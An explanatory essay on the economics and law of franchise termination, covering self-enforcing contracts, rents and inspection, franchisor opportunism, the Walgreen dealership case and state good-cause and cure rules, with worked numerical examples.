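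A firm that relies on repeat customers can cheat them by selling shoddy goods at the price of good ones. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) concludes that the firm will refrain only if its price is far enough above cost that the profit it would lose on future sales exceeds the gain from cheating. Customers therefore have to pay a premium for a product they can rely on. A franchisor is in the customers' position, so it has to let the franchisee earn more than she could elsewhere to give her something to lose.

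Paul Rubin had applied the economics of the firm to franchise contracts three years earlier. In his model, as summarised in *The Effect of Contract Regulation* (Klick, Kobayashi and Ribstein, 2006), a franchisor with many distant outlets finds supervision expensive, so it gives each owner a share of the revenue instead. That makes owners work hard, but it also rewards them for cutting corners. Klein (1995), in *The economics of franchise contracts*, argues that rents and the threat of termination discourage the corner-cutting. He calls such an arrangement self-enforcing because the franchisee keeps her side of the bargain without a court order.

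Contract terms can strengthen the threat of termination even if nobody ever enforces them in court. An exclusive territory, for example, keeps the chain's other outlets out of the owner's area, which raises her profits and so her loss on termination. Coors, the brewer, gave its wholesale distributors large exclusive territories and charged them nothing to join. The distributors had to buy refrigerated warehouses and trucks, but these would have kept most of their value after a termination. On Klein's account, a distributor stood to lose the extra profit that came with the territory.

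Lafontaine and Raynaud (2002), in *The Role of Residual Claims and Self-Enforcement in Franchise Contracting*, compare franchisors to employers who pay more than the going wage so that staff will fear dismissal. They also compare franchising to French poultry farming. Producers who sell under the government-endorsed "label rouge" quality mark are independent businesses that could cut costs at the expense of the shared label. They earn a premium price, and their association inspects them and can expel those who break its rules. Lafontaine and Raynaud think a franchisor also needs to let franchisees earn more than they could elsewhere, inspect them, and be able to end the contract. Franchisees lose nothing by being terminated if they could earn as much elsewhere, and the franchisor has to inspect to know whom to terminate.

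### Which rules need the threat behind them

Franchisees have a strong reason to run a good restaurant because they keep the profits. Lafontaine and Raynaud argue that profits and the threat of termination suit different tasks. The franchisor can't watch every shift, but an owner who manages staff badly loses money, so profits give her a reason to do much of the daily work well. They give her much less reason to buy from approved suppliers, pay for advertising or introduce a new product that will sell well nationally but poorly in her town. The franchisor can easily check whether she does these things and threaten to terminate her franchise if she refuses. Lafontaine and Raynaud cite evidence that franchisors monitor the managers of their own outlets much more often than they monitor franchisees, which fits the idea that ownership replaces some supervision.

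Franchisees may neglect some work even when this does no harm to other outlets. Klein gives an example in which a franchisor sells a product to its franchisees for $4.50 and they resell it for $5.00, with the 50 cents just covering the ordinary costs of the shop. One customer thinks the product is worth only $4.00, but a demonstration costing $3.00 would persuade him that it is worth $5.00. A franchisee won't spend $3.00 to earn 50 cents. But if the franchisor can make the product for $1.00, it earns $3.50 on the sale and wants the demonstration done. A franchisee who follows a manual that requires demonstrations therefore loses money for the franchisor's benefit, and she will do so only if the franchise as a whole is worth keeping.

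This division of labour is harder to apply to the dirty motorway restaurant, because its owner can make more money by neglecting the cleaning and the franchisor can't check the toilets from head office. The franchisor has to send inspectors often enough that the owner expects them.

### W, F and X

Brickley, Dark and Weisbach (1991), in *The Economic Effects of Franchise Termination Laws*, and Klein both treat the franchisee's choice as a comparison of two sums of money. Klick and colleagues, who summarise them, use three letters:

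- **W** is the present value of the rents the franchisee can expect from keeping the franchise. Present value means what future money is worth today, after discounting it for the wait.
- **F** is the one-off gain from cheating, meaning what the franchisee saves by breaking the rules before the franchisor stops it.
- **X** is the present value of what the outlet would yield if the franchisor ran it with its own employees.

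The franchisee complies if W is greater than F. The franchisor prefers franchising to running the outlet itself if X is less than W − F.

The subtraction makes sense if W in this second comparison means everything the outlet could yield under an owner, before the franchisor takes its share. Suppose the outlet would yield $500,000 under an owner and $450,000 under a salaried manager, who has less reason to control the wage bill. If the owner could gain $36,000 by cheating, the franchisor must leave her at least that much in future rents. It can take the other $464,000 over the years, mostly in royalties, which is more than the $450,000 it would get from running the outlet itself. If the gain from cheating rose to $60,000, the franchisor could take only $440,000 and would do better to hire a manager.

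Klein reaches the same condition by asking whether a franchisee should believe the franchisor's promise of future rents. He thinks she should if replacing franchisees with employees would cost the franchisor more than the rents do. If that cost falls below the rents, the franchisor may be tempted to take outlets even from owners who have followed every rule.

Some laws make termination slower or more expensive. Klick and colleagues reason that this raises F, because the franchisor must either pay a cheating franchisee to leave or let the cheating go on longer. Fewer outlets would then be worth franchising. Researchers have tested this prediction by comparing states with different laws.

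### A worked example

A franchisee who cheats doesn't always lose the franchise, because inspectors miss things and franchisors often forgive what they find, so we can't simply compare W with F. Let p be the chance that the franchisor discovers the cheating and terminates. A franchisee who cheats then loses p × W on average, and she complies if that is more than F, which means p must be greater than F divided by W.

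In a hypothetical case, an owner can save $36,000 by cheating once. Her franchise earns her $40,000 a year in rents, which she would lose if terminated. Her contract has ten years left, and she discounts future money at 10 per cent a year. The $40,000 due a year from now is worth about $36,400 today, and the next $40,000 about $33,100. Over ten years the total is about $246,000. Dividing $36,000 by $246,000 gives 0.146, so a chance of termination above about 15 per cent is enough to deter her.

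As the contract runs down, she has less to lose:

| Years left on the contract | W | Chance of termination needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $245,800 | 15% |
| 5 | $151,600 | 24% |
| 3 | $99,500 | 36% |
| 2 | $69,400 | 52% |
| 1 | $36,400 | 99% |

With a year to go, only near-certain termination would stop her, although the cheating saves no more than it did before.

The example assumes the owner cares only about the average outcome. An owner with most of her savings in one restaurant would probably give up $36,000 rather than run even a 10 per cent risk of losing the restaurant.

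### Renewal and the length of the contract

Lafontaine and Raynaud say that W must exceed F at every date, so near the end of the contract the franchisee needs something beyond it to look forward to, usually renewal. Suppose the owner in the example has one year left and, if she keeps to the manual, an 80 per cent chance of another ten years on the same terms. The prospect of renewal raises W from $36,400 to about $215,000, and the chance of termination needed to deter her falls from 99 to about 17 per cent. If the chance of renewal is 50 per cent, W is about $148,000 and the chance of termination needed is 24 per cent.

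This gives a franchisor a reason to renew good owners' contracts predictably and on acceptable terms. A renewal fee or a higher royalty in the new contract reduces W. Refusing renewals for reasons unrelated to performance would be worse, because other owners would notice and think their own renewals less likely. A franchisor can also reward good owners with additional outlets. The extra outlets matter most to an owner who already has restaurants nearby, because she can run them together more cheaply.

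An owner who plans to retire gains nothing from renewal, but Klein argues that the right to sell the franchise also gives her a reason to follow the manual. A buyer will pay for the rents still to come, so if she loses the franchise in her last year, she loses the sale price too. Without that right, he thinks, the arrangement would unravel. A franchisor that expected cheating in the final year would have no reason to leave any rents in it, which would remove the reward for good behaviour in the year before, and so on back to the start. The table above shows a less drastic result because it assumes that the franchisor keeps paying rents until the contract ends.

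However, a franchisee can usually sell only to a buyer the franchisor approves, and a buyer who doubts that the contract will be renewed will pay only for the remaining years.

A longer contract gives a franchise owner more to lose in the early years, but it can also make the threat of termination less believable. Lafontaine and Raynaud, using Department of Commerce figures, put the average US franchise contract at about 15 years. They say courts may be more reluctant to let a franchisor end a long contract early, or may make it pay more compensation. With a five-year contract, a franchisor unhappy with an owner can often just wait and decline to renew.

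Klick and colleagues report that Brickley, Misra and Van Horn (2006) found longer franchise contracts where franchisees make larger specific investments, meaning ones that are worth much less outside the chain, such as signs and décor in the brand's colours. The simplest explanation is that franchisees won't spend a million dollars on a building that only suits one brand without enough years to earn it back. But the same pattern would appear if franchisors chose long terms to strengthen the threat of termination, since franchisees with longer contracts have more to lose. We can't tell from the correlation alone which motive matters more.

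### What a right to cure does to the first offence

Suppose the owner in the example has a right to cure, and that her $36,000 is a saving of $3,000 a month on cleaning over a year. An inspector finds the dirt after six months, and the franchisor gives her 60 days to fix it. She restores the cleaners' hours on the last day, having saved $24,000, and pays $5,000 for a deep clean. She is $19,000 better off and still has the franchise. If no inspector had come, she would have saved $36,000. She therefore profits from a first offence whether or not the franchisor finds out, however large W is.

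The repeated-default clauses described earlier restore some of the deterrent. How much they restore depends on how many cured defaults the contract allows before the franchisor can act, and on whether old defaults eventually stop counting.

Delay, like the almost two years of failed inspections at the Super 8, has a similar effect. If the owner in the example expected to cheat for two years before termination took effect, she would save about $69,000 in present value and risk only the rents of the last eight years, worth about $176,000. The chance of termination needed to deter her would be 39 per cent rather than 15. Klein argues more generally that laws requiring notice, a chance to cure or good cause increase what a franchisee can gain by cheating, and so increase the rents a franchisor has to leave her.

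But a right to cure can also help a franchisor that wants its owners to comply. Inspectors make mistakes, and owners who follow the manual can still fail. If the owner in the example faced a 5 per cent chance each year of losing the franchise whatever she did, her W would fall from $246,000 to about $195,000. She would have less reason to follow the manual, because doing so would not protect her from that risk. Letting owners correct a default reduces the risk. Klein's analysis leaves out this benefit, which is probably one reason so many franchisors write cure periods into their contracts when no law requires them to.

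### Does McDonald's leave its franchisees rents?

All this depends on franchisees earning rents, which economists would normally expect a franchisor to charge for. If a franchise is worth $246,000 more than the owner's next best option, somebody should be willing to pay nearly $246,000 to get it.

In *Costs of Control*, Kaufmann and Lafontaine (1994) used financial data to estimate the rents that McDonald's leaves its franchisees. They put the present value at about $300,000 to $455,000 per restaurant in 1982 dollars, which Klein converts to between $460,000 and $700,000 in 1994 dollars. These are ex ante rents, meaning what remains after subtracting everything the franchisee pays to get in. An owner facing termination has already paid that money, so she would lose the ex post rents, which are larger because they don't subtract it.

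Even the lower estimate implies a strong deterrent in the example. A 15 per cent chance of losing $300,000 outweighs any saving below $45,000, an amount that would have paid for a lot of cleaning in 1982.

McDonald's initial fee was $45,000 when Klein wrote in 1995 and still $45,000 in its 2017 disclosure document, so inflation had cut its real value considerably. Kaufmann and Lafontaine think McDonald's doesn't charge more because the kind of people it wants as franchisees don't have the money. Klein finds this "incredible", since buyers of existing McDonald's restaurants manage to borrow what they need, and Coors charged no fee even though many of its distributors were already successful in business. He suspects that franchisors fear courts would make them refund a larger fee on termination. If the owner in the example had paid $246,000 for her rents and a court ordered a refund, she could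 cheat, lose the franchise, get her $246,000 back and keep the $36,000 as well.

Klein's explanation works best in the nine states he counted whose laws require franchisors to compensate terminated owners. Elsewhere it relies on judges ordering refunds under the general duty of good faith, and he gives little evidence that they do. His objection to the shortage-of-money account seems stronger than his case for his own explanation.

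An owner who could lose half a million dollars has reason to be careful, whether McDonald's left her the money on purpose or because she couldn't have paid for it. The fee she paid at the start doesn't affect this incentive, because that money is gone whatever she does next. Klein had once described such payments as a kind of bond that the franchisee forfeits by cheating, but in 1995 he called this a mistake for this reason.

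There is some evidence of rents outside McDonald's. Lafontaine and Raynaud report that Michael and Moore (1995) used a similar method and found rents in several other chains. Klein notes that many franchise systems have queues of people wanting to join, which is hard to explain if a franchise pays no better than the alternatives. If franchisors were collecting all the rents, chains with lower royalties would charge higher entry fees, but Klein cites a finding that their fees aren't noticeably higher. This evidence is about thirty years old or more, and McDonald's was an unusually successful chain. The estimates show that some franchisors leave owners enough rent to make termination a threat, but a small sandwich chain may not.

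### Where the threat fails

A strong chain can also have weak outlets that its average doesn't show. Suppose a new bypass takes away most of a restaurant's customers and its rents fall from $40,000 a year to $5,000. Ten years of those rents are now worth about $31,000, which is less than the $36,000 the owner can save by cheating, so even certain termination wouldn't deter her. Klein recognises this and says that franchisors may leave owners more than the minimum, as a margin against bad luck, but that the threat still won't work at some outlets. Owners of failing restaurants are also the most tempted to save on cleaning.

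The loss also depends on what the owner can do after termination. A McDonald's franchisee usually loses the building too, whereas the Pooniwalas could keep their hotels. Their rents were only what the Wyndham brands added, less the cost of changing the signs. Liquidated damages and non-compete clauses add to the owner's loss, which may be partly why hotel franchisors ask for such large damages.

Another objection, from the economist Lester Telser, is that full compliance can't last. If the threat of termination stops all cheating, the franchisor will stop paying for inspections, and franchisees will start to cheat once they realise that nobody is checking. Klein replies that franchisees can see how often inspectors come before they decide what to do, much as a bank robber looks at the police presence first. The franchisor keeps up its inspections because it knows that cutting them would soon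 lead to more cheating.

The reply is convincing where owners can see the inspections. The Pooniwalas, who said they paid for each visit, could count them. The reply is less convincing for things an inspector rarely checks, such as how staff speak to customers late at night.

Inspections and rents can also substitute for each other. If more frequent visits limited the owner in the example to saving $18,000 before being caught, a 7 per cent chance of termination would deter her with ten years left. Klein expects a franchisor to spend more on inspection until an extra dollar no longer reduces the gain from cheating by a dollar.

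The threat also depends on whether the franchisor acts on what it finds. The chance of termination is the product of several chances. If inspectors catch 60 per cent of cheats, the franchisor tries to terminate 40 per cent of those, and courts allow 80 per cent of the terminations, the overall chance is about 19 per cent. In the example, that would deter an owner with ten years left but not one with five. Better inspectors could raise the chance to 32 per cent at most, while a franchisor that tried to terminate every cheat it caught could raise it to 48 per cent.

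The costs described earlier give franchisors good reasons to forgive violations, and each decision to forgive may make sense by itself. But owners in the same chain talk to each other. An owner who hears that the restaurant in the next town is still open after three default notices will revise her estimate of p, perhaps regardless of what the franchisor says in its next letter.

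## How can a franchisor misuse the power to terminate?

A franchisor may want the same rents that make an owner afraid of termination. If it ends the contract of an owner with $246,000 in future rents and puts its own manager in the restaurant, it may collect much of that sum itself. When a franchisor uses termination to take value from a franchisee who has complied, economists call it franchisor opportunism.

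### Taking over a restaurant that does well

The restaurant in the earlier example earned its owner $36,000 and the franchisor $464,000, more than the franchisor could earn by running it. Now suppose a hospital opens across the road, and the restaurant would yield $700,000 under an owner or $640,000 under a manager. Royalties rise with sales, so suppose the franchisor's share grows to $540,000 and the owner's to $160,000. The franchisor would gain $100,000 by taking over the restaurant. The owner would lose $160,000, and the other $60,000 would go to higher costs, because a manager controls them less tightly.

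If a new bypass had taken customers away, instead of a new hospital bringing them in, the franchisee would have borne the loss. A franchisor that takes back only the successful restaurants gains from good luck while leaving its franchisees to bear the losses from bad luck. It can run those restaurants itself or sell them to new franchisees for a higher fee.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield explained in *Problematic Relations* (1990) why owners cannot easily protect themselves against this. They commit money that they cannot get back, under contracts too incomplete to settle how the franchisor will use its discretion later. Suppose an owner could earn $90,000 a year elsewhere and wants a 10 per cent return on the $600,000 she spends fitting out a restaurant. She will sign only if she expects at least $150,000 a year. Once the restaurant is open, the fittings would sell for only $100,000,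 because few other businesses want them. She will then stay for anything above $100,000 a year ($90,000 plus 10 per cent of the resale value). The franchisor can therefore impose up to $50,000 a year in new costs without driving her out, though she would have refused them before signing.

She could try to negotiate protection in advance, but franchisors write the contracts and usually offer them on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, according to the law professor Emerson in *Franchising in Good Faith*. He compared 100 franchise contracts from 1994 with 100 from 2013 and found that the terms had kept moving in the franchisor's favour.

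### Finding a breach, or creating one

A franchisor that wants to take over a profitable restaurant usually needs a breach to terminate the franchise, and a long manual makes one easy to find. If a manual has 300 rules and an owner follows each of them 99 per cent of the time, with lapses that are unrelated to one another, a strict inspection on any given day has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a breach. The franchisor then decides which of the owners who fail receive a notice of default.

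A franchisor can enforce the rules against an owner whose restaurant it wants, or who has complained too often, and ignore the same lapses elsewhere. The Pooniwalas similarly alleged that Wyndham inspected their Super 8 far more often than other hotels. Frequent inspections are weak evidence by themselves, because a franchisor ought to inspect a failing hotel more often. Evidence that other owners kept their franchises after equally bad scores would be stronger, but the franchisor holds those records. Under the approach the Illinois court took in *Dayan*, the franchisor's motives would not matter if the breach was real.

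The franchisor can get around an owner's right to cure by raising its standards until she cannot afford to meet them. Suppose it orders every restaurant to install a new kitchen that costs $200,000 and adds nothing to profits. If an owner has three years left on her contract and earns $40,000 a year in rents, those rents are worth only about $99,500 today. Unless she is confident of renewal, she is better off giving up the restaurant.

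A franchisor that orders a franchisee to buy new kitchen equipment may simply want modern kitchens, and a chain that could never require new equipment would soon look old. The order looks more suspicious if the franchisor exempts the restaurants it runs itself, or drops the requirement for whoever takes over the franchisee's restaurant.

### Refusing renewal to capture goodwill

A franchisor may not need a breach to end a franchise if it waits for the contract to expire. By then, regular customers and a local reputation have made the restaurant worth more than its ovens and tables. This extra value is called goodwill. Emerson warns that, without a legal requirement of good cause, a franchisor could refuse to renew its most profitable franchises and take them over.

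Most owners face this risk at some point, since only about 13 per cent of the contracts in a 1986 sample reported by Hadfield ran indefinitely. Franchisees have long claimed a right to renew even if the contract doesn't mention one, and franchisors typically reply that the right exists only if the contract grants it.

The franchisor can also take the goodwill by offering renewal at a higher price. The oil company Atlantic Richfield offered Craig Corp, a franchisee in Washington state, renewal on more onerous terms. He argued that they were financially unreasonable and amounted to a termination, for which state law required compensation. The Supreme Court of Washington disagreed, holding that less favourable terms were not a refusal to renew. Emerson thinks the company took unfair advantage of Corp. The court's position is easier to defend than Emerson allows, because the original contract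 set terms only for its own duration, and a franchisor that could never change them would be bound by terms it agreed to decades ago. Still, a right to renew is worth little if the franchisor can set any price, because an owner with $40,000 a year in rents will accept almost that much in extra annual charges before she walks away.

The threat of losing a restaurant also discourages owners from improving it. Suppose a refurbishment costs $100,000 and would raise profits by $20,000 a year for ten years. Those profits are worth about $123,000 today, which is more than the refurbishment costs. An owner who expects to lose the restaurant in three years would get back less than $50,000 and won't do it. Customers then eat in a shabbier restaurant, even if the franchisor never intended to refuse renewal.

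Franchisors can reply that the goodwill was always theirs, because customers come for the brand. That is more plausible for an outlet beside a motorway than for one in a small town, where people may come because they know the owner.

### The Walgreen drugstores

In early 1980 the drugstore company Walgreen ran its own stores and let 1,400 independent drugstores use its name under a standard dealership agreement. That April it told all 1,400 that their agreements would end on 1 October because the dealers produced an inadequate rate of return. The contracts allowed Walgreen to terminate on 30 days' notice if it decided to discontinue all such agreements.

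Thirteen drugstores in southern Wisconsin sued Walgreen. The court dismissed two stores' claims because their contracts predated the state's 1974 dealership law, and the other eleven won. In *Kealey Pharmacy & Home Care Serv. v. Walgreen Co*, the trial judge, Crabb (1984), described what the owners had invested in the Walgreen name. Willis Drug, in Evansville, joined after a Walgreen representative approached its owner in 1978. Walgreen supplied blueprints for new premises, and in 1979 the store moved across the street and more than tripled its floor space. Walgreen sent a termination letter the following year. Two other owners had each paid $10,000 for goodwill when they bought stores that already carried the Walgreen name.

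The stores promoted Walgreen even on goods that it did not supply. Their prescription labels read "Walgreen Agency", although the stores could not buy prescription drugs from the company. After the termination, customers kept bringing in Walgreen coupons, and the stores had to send those customers to Walgreen's own branches.

Wisconsin law allowed termination only if a dealer had failed to comply substantially with essential and reasonable requirements, or had acted in bad faith. Walgreen accused the dealers it terminated of neither. It argued that the law did not apply because it had treated every dealer alike. Cummings (1985) rejected this argument on appeal in *Kealey Pharmacy & Home Care Services, Inc. v. Walgreen Company*, noting that Walgreen intended to keep its own stores in the same area and open more, competing with dealers who had helped to build its reputation there.

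The eleven stores received $431,182, including $294,705 (about $27,000 a store) for lost future profits. The rest covered such things as legal fees and Walgreen-branded stock that the company had refused to buy back. The stores did not get the Walgreen name back, because Crabb thought money was adequate compensation. In a state without such a law, the 30-day clause would probably have left them with very little.

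The case is better evidence about goodwill than about franchisors seizing profitable outlets. Walgreen ended every agreement, good stores and bad, and the owners kept their premises. They also depended less on Walgreen, and so had much less to lose, than a fast-food franchisee whose whole business follows the chain's manual. They had paid no fee to join, which would put them outside the FTC's definition of a franchise, and even in 1979 they bought at most about 16 per cent of their supplies from Walgreen. After losing the Walgreen name, Delafield Pharmacy's sales fell from almost $300,000 to $254,000 in two years, while Monona Drive's rose 38 per cent in the first year.

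### Would a bad reputation stop the franchisor?

Many economists think franchisors rarely misuse the power to terminate because they need to sell more franchises. Benoliel traces this argument in *Reputation Life Cycle* (2009). Richard Epstein wrote in 1975 that a franchisor has to appear fair if it wants to keep its other franchisees. Klein and Saft made a similar point in 1985 about selling new locations. Blair and Lafontaine (2006) wrote that there was little evidence of opportunistic termination, which did not surprise them because most franchisors want to expand.

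In the hospital example, the franchisor stood to gain $100,000 by taking over the restaurant. Suppose every future buyer hears about it and offers $5,000 less for a franchise. If the franchisor plans to sell 50 more franchises, it loses $250,000 and should leave the owner alone. If it plans to sell only ten, it loses $50,000 and the takeover is still profitable.

The argument is vulnerable on this point. Hadfield pointed out that a franchisor may run out of places to sell new franchises, especially if it has promised its existing franchisees exclusive territories. She also doubted that inexperienced buyers could recognise opportunism, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether a terminated owner was cheated or ran the business badly. David Charny (1990) noted that a company taking over the franchisor may install managers who no longer want franchisees. Warren Grimes (1996) suggested that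 a franchisor could target its less-informed franchisees, or offset a bad reputation by lowering its entry fee.

Benoliel argues that a franchisor's concern for its reputation tends to protect franchisees less as the franchisor grows. A young franchisor wants to expand quickly but lacks the money to open its own outlets, so it needs franchisees and has to treat them well. As it gets richer, it would rather own the outlets and keep all the profit. Eventually it may have enough money to run the whole chain, and then it gains more by terminating franchisees than it loses from a bad reputation among them. He calls the three stages creation, erosion and collapse.

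Some evidence supports the idea that having more money makes franchisors prefer to own outlets. Benoliel cites a survey of 152 fast-food franchisors by Dant and Kaufmann (2003), which found that those with more resources leaned more towards owning outlets. Combs and Ketchen found a similar pattern in 91 restaurant chains between 1989 and 1993. But Benoliel acknowledges that other studies contradict these, and McDonald's, which has been rich for decades, still franchises nearly all its restaurants. A preference for owning new outlets also doesn't show that franchisors terminate compliant franchisees to take over theirs.

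Benoliel relies on court cases, including Walgreen's, for the final stage. He points out that the company's sales grew from $863 million in 1972 to $1,345 million in 1979, and suggests that by 1980 it could afford to run all the stores itself. This is weak evidence, because sales rose by only 56 per cent over those years while US consumer prices rose by more than 70 per cent, so sales fell after inflation.

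His other examples fit better. IGT, a gaming machine maker, dropped its exclusive distributor shortly after praising its work, and sold the machines itself. The drinks company Nantucket Allserve ended its distributors' agreements after Cadbury Schweppes bought it, much as Charny had predicted. But these cases involved distributors, and Benoliel chose ones that had ended badly, so they don't show how often mature franchisors turn on their franchisees. They still suggest that reputation protects a franchisee better in a chain that is still selling franchises than in one that has stopped or has just been sold.

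### What each kind of opportunism predicts

Laws that restrict termination make it harder for franchisors to seize outlets but easier for franchisees to cut corners. In *Incomplete Contracts and Opportunism in Franchising Arrangements*, Klick and colleagues use these laws to study which problem matters more, partly by counting fast-food outlets.

A takeover changes who runs a restaurant but doesn't close it. If the law mainly prevents takeovers, there should be more franchised outlets, fewer company-run ones and the same total. If it mainly weakens control over franchisees, fewer sites will be worth franchising, as explained earlier. The franchisor will run some of the rest itself, but others are too small or too remote to be worth the cost of a manager and will close or never open, so the total should fall.

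Suppose a state would have 1,000 outlets without the law:

| | Franchised | Company-run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the law | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| The law mainly stops takeovers | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |
| The law mainly weakens control of franchisees | 740 | 225 | 965 |

The answer therefore depends on whether any increase in company-run outlets makes up for the fall in franchised ones.

Both effects can happen at once, and a count of outlets shows only the net result. The total could even rise if people who had feared losing their investment became willing to buy franchises. The count also misses some abuses. If a franchisor takes a restaurant from one owner and sells it to another, the number of franchised outlets stays the same. If the law had stopped the takeover beside the hospital, the owner would have kept her $160,000, but the number of restaurants would not have changed.

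## What do state and federal laws require before a franchise can be ended?

No general US federal law limits a franchisor's power to end a franchise. Senator Philip Hart tried to introduce one in the late 1960s. The 1969 version of his bill allowed termination or non-renewal only for good cause, meaning that the franchisee had failed to comply substantially with reasonable and essential requirements. It also required 90 days' notice of termination. Congress never passed it, but many states used it as a model, according to *Franchising In the Legislative and Regulatory Spotlight* (Fournaris, Gans et al., 2024). Delaware enacted the first relationship law in 1970, New Jersey followed in 1971, and Washington's took effect in 1972.

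Requirements vary widely by state. A franchisor may have to give an owner in Minnesota 60 days to clean up a dirty kitchen, while an owner in North Dakota gets only the time the contract allows.

### How many states restrict termination?

Lawyers usually say about twenty states have franchise relationship laws, but their counts differ, sometimes within one paper. Krug and colleagues start with 22 states, set aside Maryland and North Dakota because those states' laws exclude most franchises, and list the other 20. A few pages later they count 20 jurisdictions but name only 19, including Puerto Rico. Fournaris and colleagues refer to 18 states but list only 17, leaving out New Jersey, whose law they describe elsewhere.

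The International Franchise Association's *State Franchise Notice Requirements*, a chart prepared for its May 2026 symposium, helps reconcile these figures. It lists 18 states with rules on ending a franchise or distributorship. Krug and colleagues' list of 20 includes Alaska, Idaho and South Dakota, which have no general relationship law according to the chart, and omits Missouri, which has one.

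Most of the other totals follow from the 18 states. Mississippi and Missouri require notice but no reason, so 16 states require a reason. The Association reads Delaware's law as covering only distributorships, and leaving it out makes 15. Adding Puerto Rico to the 18 makes 19, and adding the US Virgin Islands makes 20. The total also depends on the date, since a count made in 1990 would not include Iowa.

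Hawaii is harder to classify. The Association's chart lists a good-cause rule with a reasonable time to cure, but includes a note that the contract's terms otherwise suffice. Section 482E-6 of Hawaii's code makes it an unfair practice to terminate or refuse to renew a franchise without good cause, so Hawaii has a relationship law. But the same section also lets a franchisor act under its current terms and standards if these apply equally to all its franchisees. A franchisor that enforces a harsh rule against all of them may therefore have a defence in Hawaii that it would lack in New Jersey. Researchers listing states with strict good-cause rules could reasonably leave Hawaii out.

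### What counts as good cause

Iowa's 1992 act defined good cause broadly, as "cause based upon a legitimate business reason", which included a franchisee's failure to meet any material lawful requirement of the contract. The termination also could not be arbitrary or capricious when compared with the franchisor's actions in similar circumstances. A franchisor that ended one owner's contract over a dirty floor, after overlooking equally dirty floors at other franchises, risked breaking the law.

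California defines good cause more narrowly. Its Assembly Bill 525, which took effect on 1 January 2016, limits good cause to a franchisee's failure to substantially comply with the lawful requirements of the contract. The old rule, which still governs earlier contracts that have not been renewed since then, treats failure to comply with any lawful requirement as good cause.

The table compares these two laws with those of Illinois and Hawaii.

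| | Iowa (1992 act) | California (since 2016) | Illinois | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good cause | A legitimate business reason, including breach of a material requirement, applied consistently | Only a failure to comply substantially with the contract's lawful requirements | Includes failure to comply with the contract's lawful provisions | Includes breach of a lawful, material provision; equally applied standards are an alternative |
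| Time to cure | Reasonable, between 30 and 90 days | At least 60 days and at most 75 | Reasonable, but need not exceed 30 days | Reasonable, with no number of days |
| Repeated breaches | No cure if the franchisee repeatedly breaks the same material provision and enforcement is consistent | No cure | No cure | No separate exemption |
| Other defaults without a right to cure | Bankruptcy, abandonment, serious crime, danger to public health and others | A similar list, plus conduct that harms the brand's reputation | Abandonment, assignment of assets to creditors, serious crime | No list |

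The difference between breaking a requirement and failing to substantially comply matters most to an owner with a long manual. A strict inspector would nearly always find a breach of the 300-rule manual described earlier, but under California's current rule a few minor lapses would probably not justify termination. New Jersey also requires only substantial compliance, which one of its courts described as less than absolute adherence to every term, though the franchisee must not directly defy any of them.

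A broad definition of good cause allows terminations that have nothing to do with the franchisee's conduct. Under Iowa's wording, a court might accept Walgreen's complaint of an inadequate return as a legitimate business reason. That complaint would fail in New Jersey, where a franchisor breaks the law by terminating a franchisee that has substantially complied with the franchise's requirements, even if the franchisor acts in good faith and for a genuine reason.

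Minnesota requires franchisees to meet only "material and reasonable" requirements, so a franchisee can challenge a requirement as well as the alleged breach. In a 1995 case described by Krug and colleagues, KFC relied on a franchisee's failure to rebuild or remodel a restaurant. The court found the requirement unreasonable because KFC had not imposed it on the three nearest restaurants it owned.

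The burden of proof can matter as much as the definition. In Puerto Rico, the franchisor must prove that it had just cause. But the Iowa Legislature's *Termination* shows that a 1995 amendment in Iowa made the franchisee prove that a termination was arbitrary or capricious, although the franchisor holds the records of how it treated other owners.

The Iowa Legislature's *Franchise Agreements* (2000) further weakened the state's consistency test for contracts signed from July of that year. A termination still cannot be arbitrary or capricious, but the act no longer refers to the franchisor's conduct in similar circumstances. A franchisee can presumably still argue that unequal treatment is arbitrary, but the statute no longer requires the judge to make that comparison. The Iowa Legislature's *Franchises* explains that the old chapter remains in force for earlier contracts, though most twenty-year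 contracts from the 1990s have now expired.

### Notice and the right to cure

Some states require a franchisor to give notice before ending a franchise but don't give the franchisee a right to cure, which is a chance to fix the problem and keep the franchise. New Jersey, Nebraska and Connecticut generally require 60 days' notice, and Mississippi and Missouri require 90. Indiana also has a 90-day rule, but a contract can set a different period or require no notice.

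Minnesota and Wisconsin generally require 90 days' notice of termination and 60 days to cure, and the two periods can run at the same time. Wyndham gave the Pooniwalas these same periods. Franchisees usually have less time to pay overdue fees, with ten days in Wisconsin and five in California.

A longer cure period lets a dishonest owner save more money, but perhaps not much more. The owner in the earlier example saved $3,000 a month by cutting the cleaning. After a notice, she could continue for 30 days in Illinois and up to 75 in California, where she could save an extra $4,500. If the inspector took six months to discover the dirt, she would already have saved $18,000. Sending an inspector two months sooner would reduce her savings by $6,000, so the franchisor would gain more from that than from Illinois's shorter cure period.

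The rules on repeated breaches probably matter more. Rhode Island generally lets a franchisee cure three times in any 12 months. Suppose an owner there stops cleaning properly, an inspector notices after two months, and she cures on the thirtieth day. She has saved $9,000 and pays $5,000 for a deep clean, which leaves her $4,000 ahead. If she does this three times a year, she gains $12,000. The franchisor could stop her only under one of the exceptions, for instance by showing that the dirt had materially damaged the brand's goodwill.

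Illinois is much stricter with franchisees, since a franchisor there need not offer a chance to cure after repeated breaches. In a 2024 bankruptcy case, *In re Neely Group*, the court held that "repeatedly" means more than once, so two defaults within twelve months were enough. This deters owners from repeatedly letting standards slip, but an honest owner could also lose her restaurant over two minor lapses in a year. Iowa's 1995 amendment was a compromise that let franchisees cure three material breaches in twelve months. The franchisor could terminate for the next one without offering a chance to cure. Iowa's 2000 act returned to a looser exemption for repeated failures, whether or not the franchisee had corrected them.

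A franchisor can also lose because it wrote the notice badly. A California notice must state the reasons for termination and the date it takes effect. In Minnesota, a notice about unpaid fees must give the exact amount the franchisee must pay. New Jersey requires the franchisor to list all its reasons, and terminating for an unlisted reason is a separate violation. These rules make it harder for a franchisor to terminate first and look for a justification once the franchisee sues.

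### Defaults exempt from cure

Most statutes that give a right to cure exclude defaults that a franchisee cannot undo or that are too dangerous to leave uncorrected for a month. Bankruptcy, abandonment and serious crime are the usual examples. In Iowa and California, closing for five consecutive days when the outlet should be open can count as abandonment. California also allows immediate termination if the franchisor reasonably decides that continued operation would be an imminent danger to public health or safety.

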